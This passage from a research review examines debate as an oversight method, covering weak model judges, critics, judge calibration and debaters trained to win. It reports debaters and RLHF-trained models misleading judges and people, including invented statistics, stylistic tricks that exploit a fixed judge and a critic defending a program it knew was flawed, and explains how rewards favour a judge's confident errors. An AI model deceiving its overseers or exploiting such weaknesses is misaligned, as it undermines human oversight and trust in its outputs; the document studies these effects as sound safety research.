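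An analysis of 24 wrong verdicts by the strongest judge suggests why better debaters helped so little. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A better honest debater could not have done much more. In the 12 debates about common misconceptions, half of the errors came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

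### When both debaters are wrong

In all of these debates, exactly one side was right. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research reported experiments in which debaters wrote their own solutions and the judge could accept both or neither. The tasks were Python programming and ARC-AGI, puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and the open model Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B.

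Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, the same in four and better in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well with the solutions alone as it did after a debate. In the programming debates between GPT-5-mini models, the judge accepted 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 39% after two consultancies and 30% with no speeches. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was correct 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after the consultancies.

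Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who sees two debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That conclusion is correct when an experimenter has assigned one side the correct answer, but debaters who choose their own answers can both be wrong.

The researchers later found a problem with the programming result: many of the automatic tests that decided whether a program was correct were faulty. One task asked for a series of dates from a start day to an end day, both included. Both debaters' programs returned ten dates for 1 to 10 January, and the judge reasonably accepted both, but the test accepted only nine dates, so the verdict was counted as an error. The February experiments had already used a partly repaired set of tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a second review, which flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 original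 tasks and attributed the 90% figure to them. The ARC-AGI puzzles have exact answers, and there too debate beat consultancy in only one condition, in which the debaters chose the best of four speeches.

### One proposer and one critic

For the May 2026 version of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal changed the tasks and the protocol. They used 976 competitive programming problems with improved tests and the 120 puzzles of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

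One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy, the critic, decides for itself whether it agrees and argues for that view. Both write their speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds, and the weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution alone.

Because most solutions were correct, accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

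$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, $FP$ the wrong ones it accepted and $FN$ the correct ones it rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

The last three columns of the table are approximate rates calculated from the published counts.

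| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Wrong solutions judge accepted after consultancy | Wrong solutions judge accepted after debate | Wrong solutions critic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 | 61% | 33% | 27% |
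| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | 38% | 43% | 37% |

The gains were statistically significant in the first three pairings. Debate roughly halved the share of wrong solutions that two of those judges accepted, without making them reject many more correct ones. In the last two pairings, debate made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

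Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the first three pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

The result for Qwen3.5-35B depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and to devise its own test of the program. When the researchers removed these demands, consultancy improved and the gain from debate fell to 0.073. The sceptical instructions may also have led the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly described a working program, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that an earlier line of code prevented.

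### How able a judge has to be

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested that debate may need judges of some minimum ability. The two sets of experiments partly fit this idea. Neither Gemma 7B nor Qwen3-4B did better with debate than alone. The smallest judges apparently cannot tell which of two capable advocates has the better argument.

A judge's ability to solve a problem does not determine whether it benefits from a debate about it. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Opus 4.5 solved 29%, yet both judged better after a debate. Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gpt-oss-20B solved 59%, but debate did not improve their judging. Although puzzles and programs differ too much for a direct comparison, a judge can clearly use criticism of a solution it could not have found itself. On the puzzles, the critic could point to a rule that contradicted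 one of the worked examples, and the judge could check the contradiction square by square.

A minimum level of judge skill does not explain the gpt-oss result. Under the main instructions, gpt-oss-20B judged solutions better unaided than Qwen3.5-35B, with a macro-F1 of 0.79 against 0.66. But its critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. From five pairings, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal hypothesize that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

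Debate also seems to help less when the judge is as strong as the debaters. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B as judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the critic's own model, raised the macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81. The macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.84, so the advantage of debate shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. The same limit may explain why, in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from judging debates between equally strong models when no text was hidden.

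In June 2026, the Palaestra team added three sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy when Qwen3.5-35B or gpt-oss-20B judged, but not significantly when Qwen3-4B did. The minimum judge ability needed for debate to help therefore seems to vary by subject, since gpt-oss-20B had gained nothing from debate on code. But gpt-oss-20B judged mathematics about as well from the solution alone (0.750) as after a debate (0.746), so for this judge debate only avoided the harm done by the consultant's one-sided defence. Qwen3-4B did best with the solution alone, scoring 0.625 compared with 0.575 after a debate.

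### Verdicts that follow the critic

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within three points of the critic's. The judges might have checked the critic's arguments and found them sound, or just repeated its verdict.

The researchers had Claude Opus label the reasoning behind a sample of correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judges did work of their own in at least 91% of these verdicts after a full debate. The weaker judges did so less often when a critic was present. The rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82% after a consultancy to 31% after a debate. No person checked these labels, and they cover only correct verdicts.

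The June results suggest much more deference. The team compared judges' recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that a judge labels correctly, depending on whether the critic was right:

| Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The researchers concluded that the judges were probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, although they were instructed to check everything. Some of the drop must have another cause, since solutions that mislead a strong critic are also harder to judge. To separate the two causes, the team would have to compare each judge with and without the critic on the solutions the critic misjudged.

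If a judge does copy the critic, its confidence should equal the critic's reliability. The preprint scores verdicts only as right or wrong, but its counts of the critics' decisions show what a calibrated copying judge ought to say:

| Critic | Right when it endorses a solution | Right when it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 91% | 85% |
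| gpt-oss-120B | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 81% | 67% |

A judge can easily be overconfident when the proposer and critic agree. Opus 4.6 as proposer was right on about 60% of the puzzles. A judge that assumes the critic correctly assesses 90% of both right and wrong solutions would be 93% confident in a solution the critic endorses. But the critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions, so the judge should be only 74% confident. A judge that copied the critic and reported 93% confidence on every endorsed puzzle would be wrong on about one in four of them, and no confidence threshold could separate those errors from the right verdicts, because all of them would have the same confidence.

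In two transcripts, the judge did not follow the critic's verdict. In one, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic correctly warned that the program failed on this input but misstated what it printed. The judge falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the solution with 0.99 confidence.

In the other case, the program had to build a tree from *n* points with a given total of branch sizes, and it accepted some totals that are too small for any tree. The critic had officially endorsed the program. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out that the program's limit on the total was wrong, but decided to keep defending the program because it had been instructed never to change position. This reasoning evidently stayed in the transcript, since the proposer replied to the doubts. The judge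 then tested a tree of three points and correctly rejected the solution. If the judge had seen only the critic's official verdict, it would have had one more reason to be confident in the wrong answer.

### Critics from the same family

In all five pairings, the judge, critic and proposer came from the same model family, and the critic and proposer were copies of one model. Models with similar training may overlook the same flaws. In 85% to 100% of the wrong endorsements in the labelled sample, the critic accepted the proposer's framing of the problem instead of testing it.

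A judge who does check the solution may mistake the critic's agreement for independent confirmation. Working alone, Opus 4.5 accepted about 41% of the wrong puzzle solutions and 65% of the correct ones, so 71% of the solutions it accepted were correct. If its mistakes were unrelated to the critic's, 82% of the solutions that both accepted would be correct. If the judge accepted only solutions that the critic also accepted, the critic's endorsement would add nothing, and the figure would stay at 71%. The judge cannot tell from a single debate which of these cases applies.

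A critic from a different model family than the judge might have different blind spots, but a weak judge might also find its arguments harder to follow. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal have not published results for such a critic. Their code release includes the saved outputs of each debate, so other researchers should be able to count how often the judge and critic were wrong about the same solutions.

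## How sure small models are when a falsehood persuades them

Neither team that tested weak judges reported how sure the smallest models were of their wrong verdicts. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) measured this for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and proposed a new error rate that gives more weight to confident mistakes. The judges were usually less confident when wrong, but the new rate cannot show this, and later work casts doubt on the confidence ratings used to calculate it.

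### A neutral explainer against an advocate

The questions came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. For each question, one agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally, under instructions to avoid persuasive techniques. A second agent received a false answer from the dataset and defended it forcefully and emotionally, without admitting doubt. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for example, the second agent replied "Absolutely not" and credited their unique immune system. Each agent wrote once, without seeing the other's text.

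The same model played both agents and the judge. As judge, it read the two answers in random order, picked one, gave a one-sentence reason and rated its confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (absolute certainty). Agarwal and Khanna repeated this with ten word limits, from 30 to 300 words.

They also measured confidence from token probabilities. In a separate run, they ended the judge's prompt with each answer in turn and recorded the probability the model gave to each ending. The token score is the larger probability divided by the sum of the two, so it is always between 0.5 and 1. To get a combined confidence, they divided the judge's rating by five and multiplied it by the token score. A judge with a rating of 4 and a token score of 0.92 has a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

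### The weighted override rate

The persuasion override rate (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted version (CW-POR) is the share of the judge's total confidence that went to false answers:

$$\text{POR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i, \qquad \text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if verdict $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $c_i$ is the combined confidence. Take five invented verdicts:

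| Verdict | Rating | Token score | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right | 4 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Right | 3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Two of the five verdicts are wrong, so the POR is 40%. The wrong verdicts hold 1.35 of the total confidence of 3.50, so the CW-POR is 38.6%. It is slightly lower because this judge was slightly less confident when wrong, at 0.675 on average against 0.717 when right. In general,

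$$\text{CW-POR} = \text{POR} \times \frac{\text{mean confidence when wrong}}{\text{mean confidence overall}}.$$

The weighted rate therefore combines how often the judge is wrong with how its confidence in wrong verdicts compares with its usual confidence. Very different judges can have the same score:

| Judge | POR | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence when right | CW-POR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
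| A | 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 30% |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% |
| C | 20% | 0.90 | 0.525 | 30% |

Judge A is wrong half the time, but its low confidence is a useful warning. Judge C makes the fewest errors, but most of its highest-confidence verdicts are wrong. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.2 would have a CW-POR of 70%, even though Agarwal and Khanna interpret a high CW-POR as a sign that a judge is confident in its mistakes.

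A reader with both rates could use the formula to separate frequent errors from confident ones, but the paper compares models, lengths and question types using only CW-POR.

Another flaw in the token score is that it may not belong to the answer the judge picked, because it is always the larger of the two shares. If a judge's written reply picks the false answer while its token probabilities favour the true one by 92% to 8%, the verdict counts as wrong with a token score of 0.92, although the false answer's share was only 0.08. Agarwal and Khanna do not report how often the written replies and token probabilities disagreed.

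### Results by model and length

Agarwal and Khanna plot their results without listing the values, so their description gives only the direction of each pattern.

| Model | CW-POR as the word limit rises | Confidence in wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Dips at 90–120 words, higher again at 300 | Falls with longer arguments |
| Mistral (7 billion) | Dips at 90–120 words, then climbs | Steady, much as for right verdicts |
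| Granite 3.2 (8 billion) | Dips at 90–120 words, higher again at 300 | Steady, much as for right verdicts |
| Qwen (14 billion) | Dips at 90–120 words | Falls with longer arguments |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | Comparatively low and steady after the dip | Ratings stay fairly high |

In all five models, token scores were usually higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The judges' own ratings also tended to be lower for wrong verdicts, except in Phi-4. Its weighted rate was comparatively low, but its ratings were little help in spotting the errors it did make.

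Agarwal and Khanna suggest that 90 to 120 words is enough to explain the truth but too little for rhetoric to overwhelm the judge. The evidence for such a precise range is limited. If each model judged all 817 questions at each length, an error rate near 30% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring lengths could be due to chance. The two agents' word limits also changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of longer falsehoods from that of longer explanations.

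Comparing the models is also difficult because each one judged its own arguments. Phi-4 might be a good judge, or it might only look like one because it is poor at defending falsehoods.

Most of the models had a higher weighted rate on the questions that TruthfulQA labels non-adversarial. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that judges are less suspicious of ordinary-looking questions. A simpler explanation is that the label depends on GPT-3, a model from 2020. The adversarial questions are those left after the dataset's makers removed ones that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and they need not be the hardest for models released years later.

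### What the judge would have said without the arguments

Calling every wrong verdict a "persuasion override" assumes that the argument changed the judge's mind. Agarwal and Khanna did not ask the judge to choose between the two answers without arguments, so they cannot tell how many errors it would have made anyway. One question asked which historic Spanish football club wore white and black and helped found the national league. The correct answer was Real Unión, and the advocate argued for Real Madrid. A model that did not know the answer could easily have chosen the more famous club without persuasion.

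*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares plausible explanations with deliberately persuasive ones, though not in debates. Fourteen models that can process both images and text judged candidate answers, first alone and then with an explanation. Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when given a plausible explanation, and 12.5 points less often when given a deliberately persuasive one. If this also holds for text debates, an advocate's emotional language may matter less than whether it gives a reason at all.

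High initial confidence only partly protected judges from persuasion. After reading an explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect", and called 23% of them "definitely correct". With an empty explanation that didn't support the answer, these figures were 10% and 7%. The changed format or chance therefore caused some of the reversals, but the explanation's content caused most of them.

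The single turn also prevents the rebuttal that debate is supposed to add. The honest agent never sees the false claim, so it cannot point out that a strong immune system doesn't make cancer impossible. Further rounds favoured the honest side in Khan and colleagues' debates, and in the Palaestra experiments even the critics' opening statements responded to a solution they had read. Agarwal and Khanna's test is closer to a model reading two conflicting web pages, which is the use they had in mind. It gives little evidence of how often a dishonest debater would beat an opponent who could reply.

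The instructions also forbade the honest agent to be persuasive and told the dishonest one to be as forceful as possible. Most debate experiments give both sides the same instructions. The override rate here therefore combines the effects of a false answer and of unequal instructions about style.

The models may also have seen the questions in training. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, along with its correct and false answers, and the five models came later. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) examined six other multiple-choice benchmarks and found that between 1% and 45% of their content had leaked into the training data of popular models. The leaked questions raised scores by up to 14% on one benchmark but minimally on another. A judge that remembers the right answer would resist the advocate and be sure of its verdict, which could lower the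 override rate and widen the gap between confidence in right and wrong verdicts. On new questions, the judges might be fooled more often, and their confidence might differ less between right and wrong verdicts. Agarwal and Khanna did not test for leaked questions.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

A judge's confidence on *TruthfulQA* can be checked against the correct answers, but *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) detected overconfidence without any. Ten models held 60 three-round debates on policy questions, and each debater privately rated its own chance of winning from 0 to 100. Exactly one side wins, so two ratings that add up to more than 100 indicate overconfidence.

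Debaters gave themselves a 72.9% chance of winning on average at the start and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both rated their chances at 75% or more. Since exactly half of all debaters win, the final ratings were 33 percentage points too high on average. The AI jury that picked the winners was unreliable, but this doesn't affect the 33-point figure, which is the same whoever won.

A difference in skill could not justify the debaters' confidence either, because when a model debated a copy of itself, its average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told the model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, its confidence started at 50% but rose to 57.1%. Each debater apparently gave its own arguments more weight than its opponent's.

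A debater has been told to win, so a high rating may be part of the role and not an honest forecast. Judges aren't assigned a side, so these results do not show that they are equally overconfident. The results do matter for the original debate proposal, which relies on the losing side to resign. A debater that becomes surer of winning in every round would have no reason to resign, even if it had lost the argument.

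### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The debaters' ratings were stated confidence, which can differ from a token score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other.

Small models often state nearly the same confidence in every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven open models, and six of them gave a confidence of at least 95% in more than 87% of their usable replies. Token probabilities did not usefully predict their stated confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered 16% to 29% of ten-option exam questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token confidence on the same questions.

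If a judge rates its confidence in every verdict 5 out of 5, only the token score affects the weighting in CW-POR. The ratings in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment did vary, but multiplying the rating by the token score hides any disagreement between them. A rating of 5 with a token score of 0.6 gives the same combined confidence as a rating of 3 with a token score of 1.0, although the first rating indicates certainty and the second only moderate confidence.

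In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how well both kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, including TruthfulQA. In one test, they gave a model an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, which is close to what a debate judge does. The models rated the correct answer just 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs and favored the wrong answer in 22%.

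Token scores were not reliably better, because they depended on the text that came before the answer. The measure here is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than a coin flip. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and calculated its token score in different contexts:

| Confidence measure | Mean confidence | AUROC |
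|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | n/a | 0.702 |

Whether token scores beat stated confidence therefore depended on the prompt. This is a reason for caution about CW-POR, since Agarwal and Khanna calculated token scores in a separate run, with a different prompt from the one that produced the verdict. The effect may be small for a judge that only chooses between A and B. When Kim and Kang gave the models lettered options, the context changed the AUROC by only 0.043 on average. A threshold set on token scores under one prompt should still be rechecked before it is used with another.

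### Confident arguments and sound arguments

Token probabilities can also be calculated for every word of a debater's argument. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, asked whether an argument written with high token confidence is also good. They proposed to study essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions, but reported results only for essays. One agent, the Constructor, argued for an essay's strengths, and another, the Auditor, criticised them. A third model was meant to read both and assign the score. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments. GPT-5-mini rated each one for following instructions, justifying its claims and citing evidence, and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence.

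Token confidence started high, dropped within the first 50 tokens, levelled off, and became erratic near the end. The Constructor's confidence was about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's through the middle of the response.

| | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between token confidence and rated quality | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| AUROC for detecting critical failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |

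Low token confidence was thus a fairly good warning of a serious failure in a supportive argument but a weak one in a critical argument. This is discouraging for debate because much of the useful work there is criticism. Even these correlations are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the token probabilities and reported the strongest result for each measure of quality.

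The results do not show whether confident arguments lead to correct verdicts. Keramati and colleagues planned to compare token confidence with the accuracy of the final answer but had not yet reported that comparison. GPT-5-mini's ratings cannot replace it, because the model was told to ignore whether the agent's position was correct. An agent that defended a false answer with clear reasoning and specific but selective evidence could get the highest rating.

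## Debaters trained to win over a model judge

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the debaters instructions and sometimes kept only the best of several drafts, but winning a debate never changed the model. Under the original proposal it would, and whatever behavior wins would become more common. Debaters could then earn reward from any kind of question on which the judge is confidently wrong. Several teams have trained debaters this way since 2023. They report how accurate the judges remained but say much less about how confident the judges were.

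### The value of a confident mistake

Suppose a debater's reward is the final probability the judge assigns to its answer. On one kind of question, a good argument for the true answer gets a reward of 0.8, and an ordinary argument for the false answer gets 0.2. The debater then happens to write a misleading argument for the false answer. An uncertain judge cannot tell whether the argument is sound and assigns the false answer a probability of 0.5, while an overconfident judge assigns it 0.9.

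| Argument | Reward from the uncertain judge | Reward from the overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good, for the true answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, for the false answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Misleading, for the false answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the model chooses its own answer, it still earns more reward for the true answer with the uncertain judge. With the overconfident judge, it earns 0.1 more for the false answer, so training moves it towards that answer. If the experimenters assign the sides, the misleading argument increases the dishonest debater's reward with either judge, by 0.7 with the overconfident judge and 0.3 with the uncertain one.

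A judge with a low expected calibration error could still have this weakness. If these questions make up 5% of the training set and the judge gives 90% to the false answer on every one, they add at most 0.045 to the error, but the debater still gets a reward of 0.9 on one question in 20.

### Calibrating the judge before training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) calibrated their judge before training any debaters. They used QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge. Each debate had two rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time.

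The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident before tuning, as Khan and colleagues had also found, and it sided with consultants 72% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,611 debate and consultancy transcripts from the New York experiment and from Khan and colleagues, with the human judges' verdicts and confidence as labels. It therefore learned to imitate judges who were wrong in roughly 10% of these cases. Although the researchers trained it to state its confidence, they got better calibration from the token probabilities it gave to each debater's name. On held-out transcripts, the tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both formats.

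The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned on speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that gives a model pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely. To produce the pairs, they had the model debate itself:

1. They picked one side of a debate as the target. The target wrote two speeches instead of one at each turn, so a two-round debate branched into four versions.
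2. The judge read all four and gave a probability for the target's answer in each.
3. Each second-round speech received the probability from its own version. Each opening speech received the average from the two versions that contained it.

Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the difference. If the two speeches earned judge probabilities $C_0$ and $C_1$, the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

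$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\bigl(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ again turns log-odds into a probability and $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. A speech that brings the judge to 90%, paired with one that brings it to 50%, gets a preference of 94%. A speech that brings the judge to only 55% gets 59% against the same rival. Ordinary DPO would treat both as certain wins. The graded version trains hardest wherever the judge's confidence moves most, whether or not it moves towards the truth.

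The published settings show how far this could go. A second constant, $\beta$, holds the model close to its starting point and was 0.5. The main term of the training objective is at its minimum when the odds of the first speech over the second have grown by a factor of

$$e^{(\gamma/\beta)(C_0 - C_1)} = e^{14 \times 0.4} \approx 270.$$

If the model began by writing a misleading speech once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge gave that speech 90% and the others 50%, the model would end up writing it about one time in five. If the judge gave every speech 50%, the frequency would not change. The real model would probably not reach one in five, because each of the two rounds of training added only 7,512 pairs, about 15 of which would contain such a speech.

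### What form the reward takes

Arnesen and colleagues also tried using the logarithm of the judge's probability or its log-odds as the reward. The three rewards differ in how much a debater gains by making an already convinced judge more confident.

| Reward | Gain when the judge goes from 50% to 90% | Gain when the judge goes from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Logarithm | 0.59 | 0.10 |
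| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.40 |

A log-odds reward gives more for raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% than for raising it from 50% to 90%. When the judge is wrong, the reward is therefore largest for the judge's most confident errors, which a reader would be least likely to check. After one round of training, the plain probability reward produced the best debater, which won 58% of the time against the log-odds version and 59% against the logarithmic one. All three beat ordinary DPO. The researchers chose between the rewards by win rate and do not report how each affected the judge's confidence.

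### More accurate verdicts, unknown calibration

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the model before self-play. On 433 test questions, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). The researchers never rewarded the debaters for the judge's accuracy, so this is some evidence against the worry that training debaters to win makes judges less accurate. The trained debater also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before.

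Debaters' replies to each other apparently contributed little to judges' accuracy. Judges were as accurate after one round, when neither debater had seen the other's argument, as after two. They were right 77% of the time in debates, 75% when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% when they read a single consultant.

Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The judge voted for the untrained consultant 36% of the time and for the fully trained one 50% of the time. If the judge's accuracy was 68% both before and after training, dishonest consultants won its vote 18% of the time before training and 32% after, while honest ones won it 54% of the time before and 68% after. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotes, though this trend was barely significant, and 98%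 of the quoted material in its second speech repeated quotes from its first.

Some of what the consultant learned worked mainly on this judge. When the researchers showed the speeches to an untuned GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Having an opponent seems to have kept the debaters from relying on this judge's particular weaknesses, though models of the same family may share some of them.

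Arnesen and colleagues show the judge's calibration only on held-out transcripts, before debater training, and publish no calibration curve for the trained debaters. A judge's calibration depends on the transcripts it reads, and training the debaters changes those transcripts. Even before self-play began, a judge trained to expect consultants to be right half of the time voted for the first consultant model only 36% of the time. The researchers suggest that this consultant may have been weaker than the human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants in the judge's training data, or simply different from them.

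The debaters' rewards can't show a change in the judge's confidence either. In self-play, one side's probability is always 1 minus the other's, so the average reward stays at 0.5 even if the judge goes from 60% confidence in every winner to 99%. If the judge's average confidence in its verdicts rose by ten points while its accuracy rose by four, debate training would have made the judge both more accurate and more overconfident. The researchers could check this without running new debates, because they had the judge's probabilities and the right answers for all 433 questions.

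### Anthropic's single-speech debates

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier effort to train debaters based on Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model after each attempt according to its reward. Each debater wrote one speech about a hidden QuALITY story without seeing the other's speech. The winner's reward was the gap between the judge's log-probabilities for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that gap.

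At first, the judge stayed fixed. In the discussion below the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a team member recalled that the debater then learned stylistic phrases the judge favoured. When arguing for a wrong answer, it would start by saying that the right answer might look correct at first glance but that a closer look favoured its own. This opening contains no evidence from the story and would fit almost any question.

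The team dealt with this by training the judge alongside the debater to predict the correct answers. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over the same range of debaters at each stage, so the gain came from improvements in the judge. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

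Updating the judge stops a trick from working soon after the debater finds it, but it requires questions with known answers. On questions that nobody can check, developers would have to hope that the judge's training had already covered the tricks debaters would use. The team did not report calibration in its update and, for simplicity, did not let the judge abstain.

### People misled by ordinary training

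Neither project tested trained debaters on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did test trained models on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, but the models had no opponent. They trained one model to answer QuALITY questions with a supporting argument and another to write programs. For the questions, they compared a general reward model with a task-specific one trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study.

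The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program. The readers had three minutes with the story, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Training raised people's approval rate for the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
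|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent about as much time on the trained models' outputs as before, so they had not become lazier. One trained model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct outputs, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards were probably the cause.

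Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model was trained, they rated its wrong QuALITY answers at 100% more often. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that people know programs often contain hidden bugs and so hesitate to call one flawless.

The researchers warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, and the payments show why. On the programs, evaluators who gave 100% confidence earned nine dollars for a correct verdict and one dollar for a wrong one. At 75% the amounts were four and two dollars, and an answer of 50% always paid two. An evaluator who was purely guessing would therefore expect five dollars from answering 100%, three from 75% and two from 50%. On the questions, pay depended only on the verdict, so stated confidence did not affect it. But the schemes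 were the same before and after training, so they cannot by themselves explain why confidence in wrong outputs rose.

### Reinforcement learning against weaker judges

In the New York and Anthropic experiments, the judge was about as capable as the debaters or more so, and its only disadvantage was not having the story. In the summer of 2026, two teams published reinforcement learning experiments with a weaker judge. Both used a proposer and a critic, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did, but these teams trained the models on the verdicts. Both used mathematics problems.

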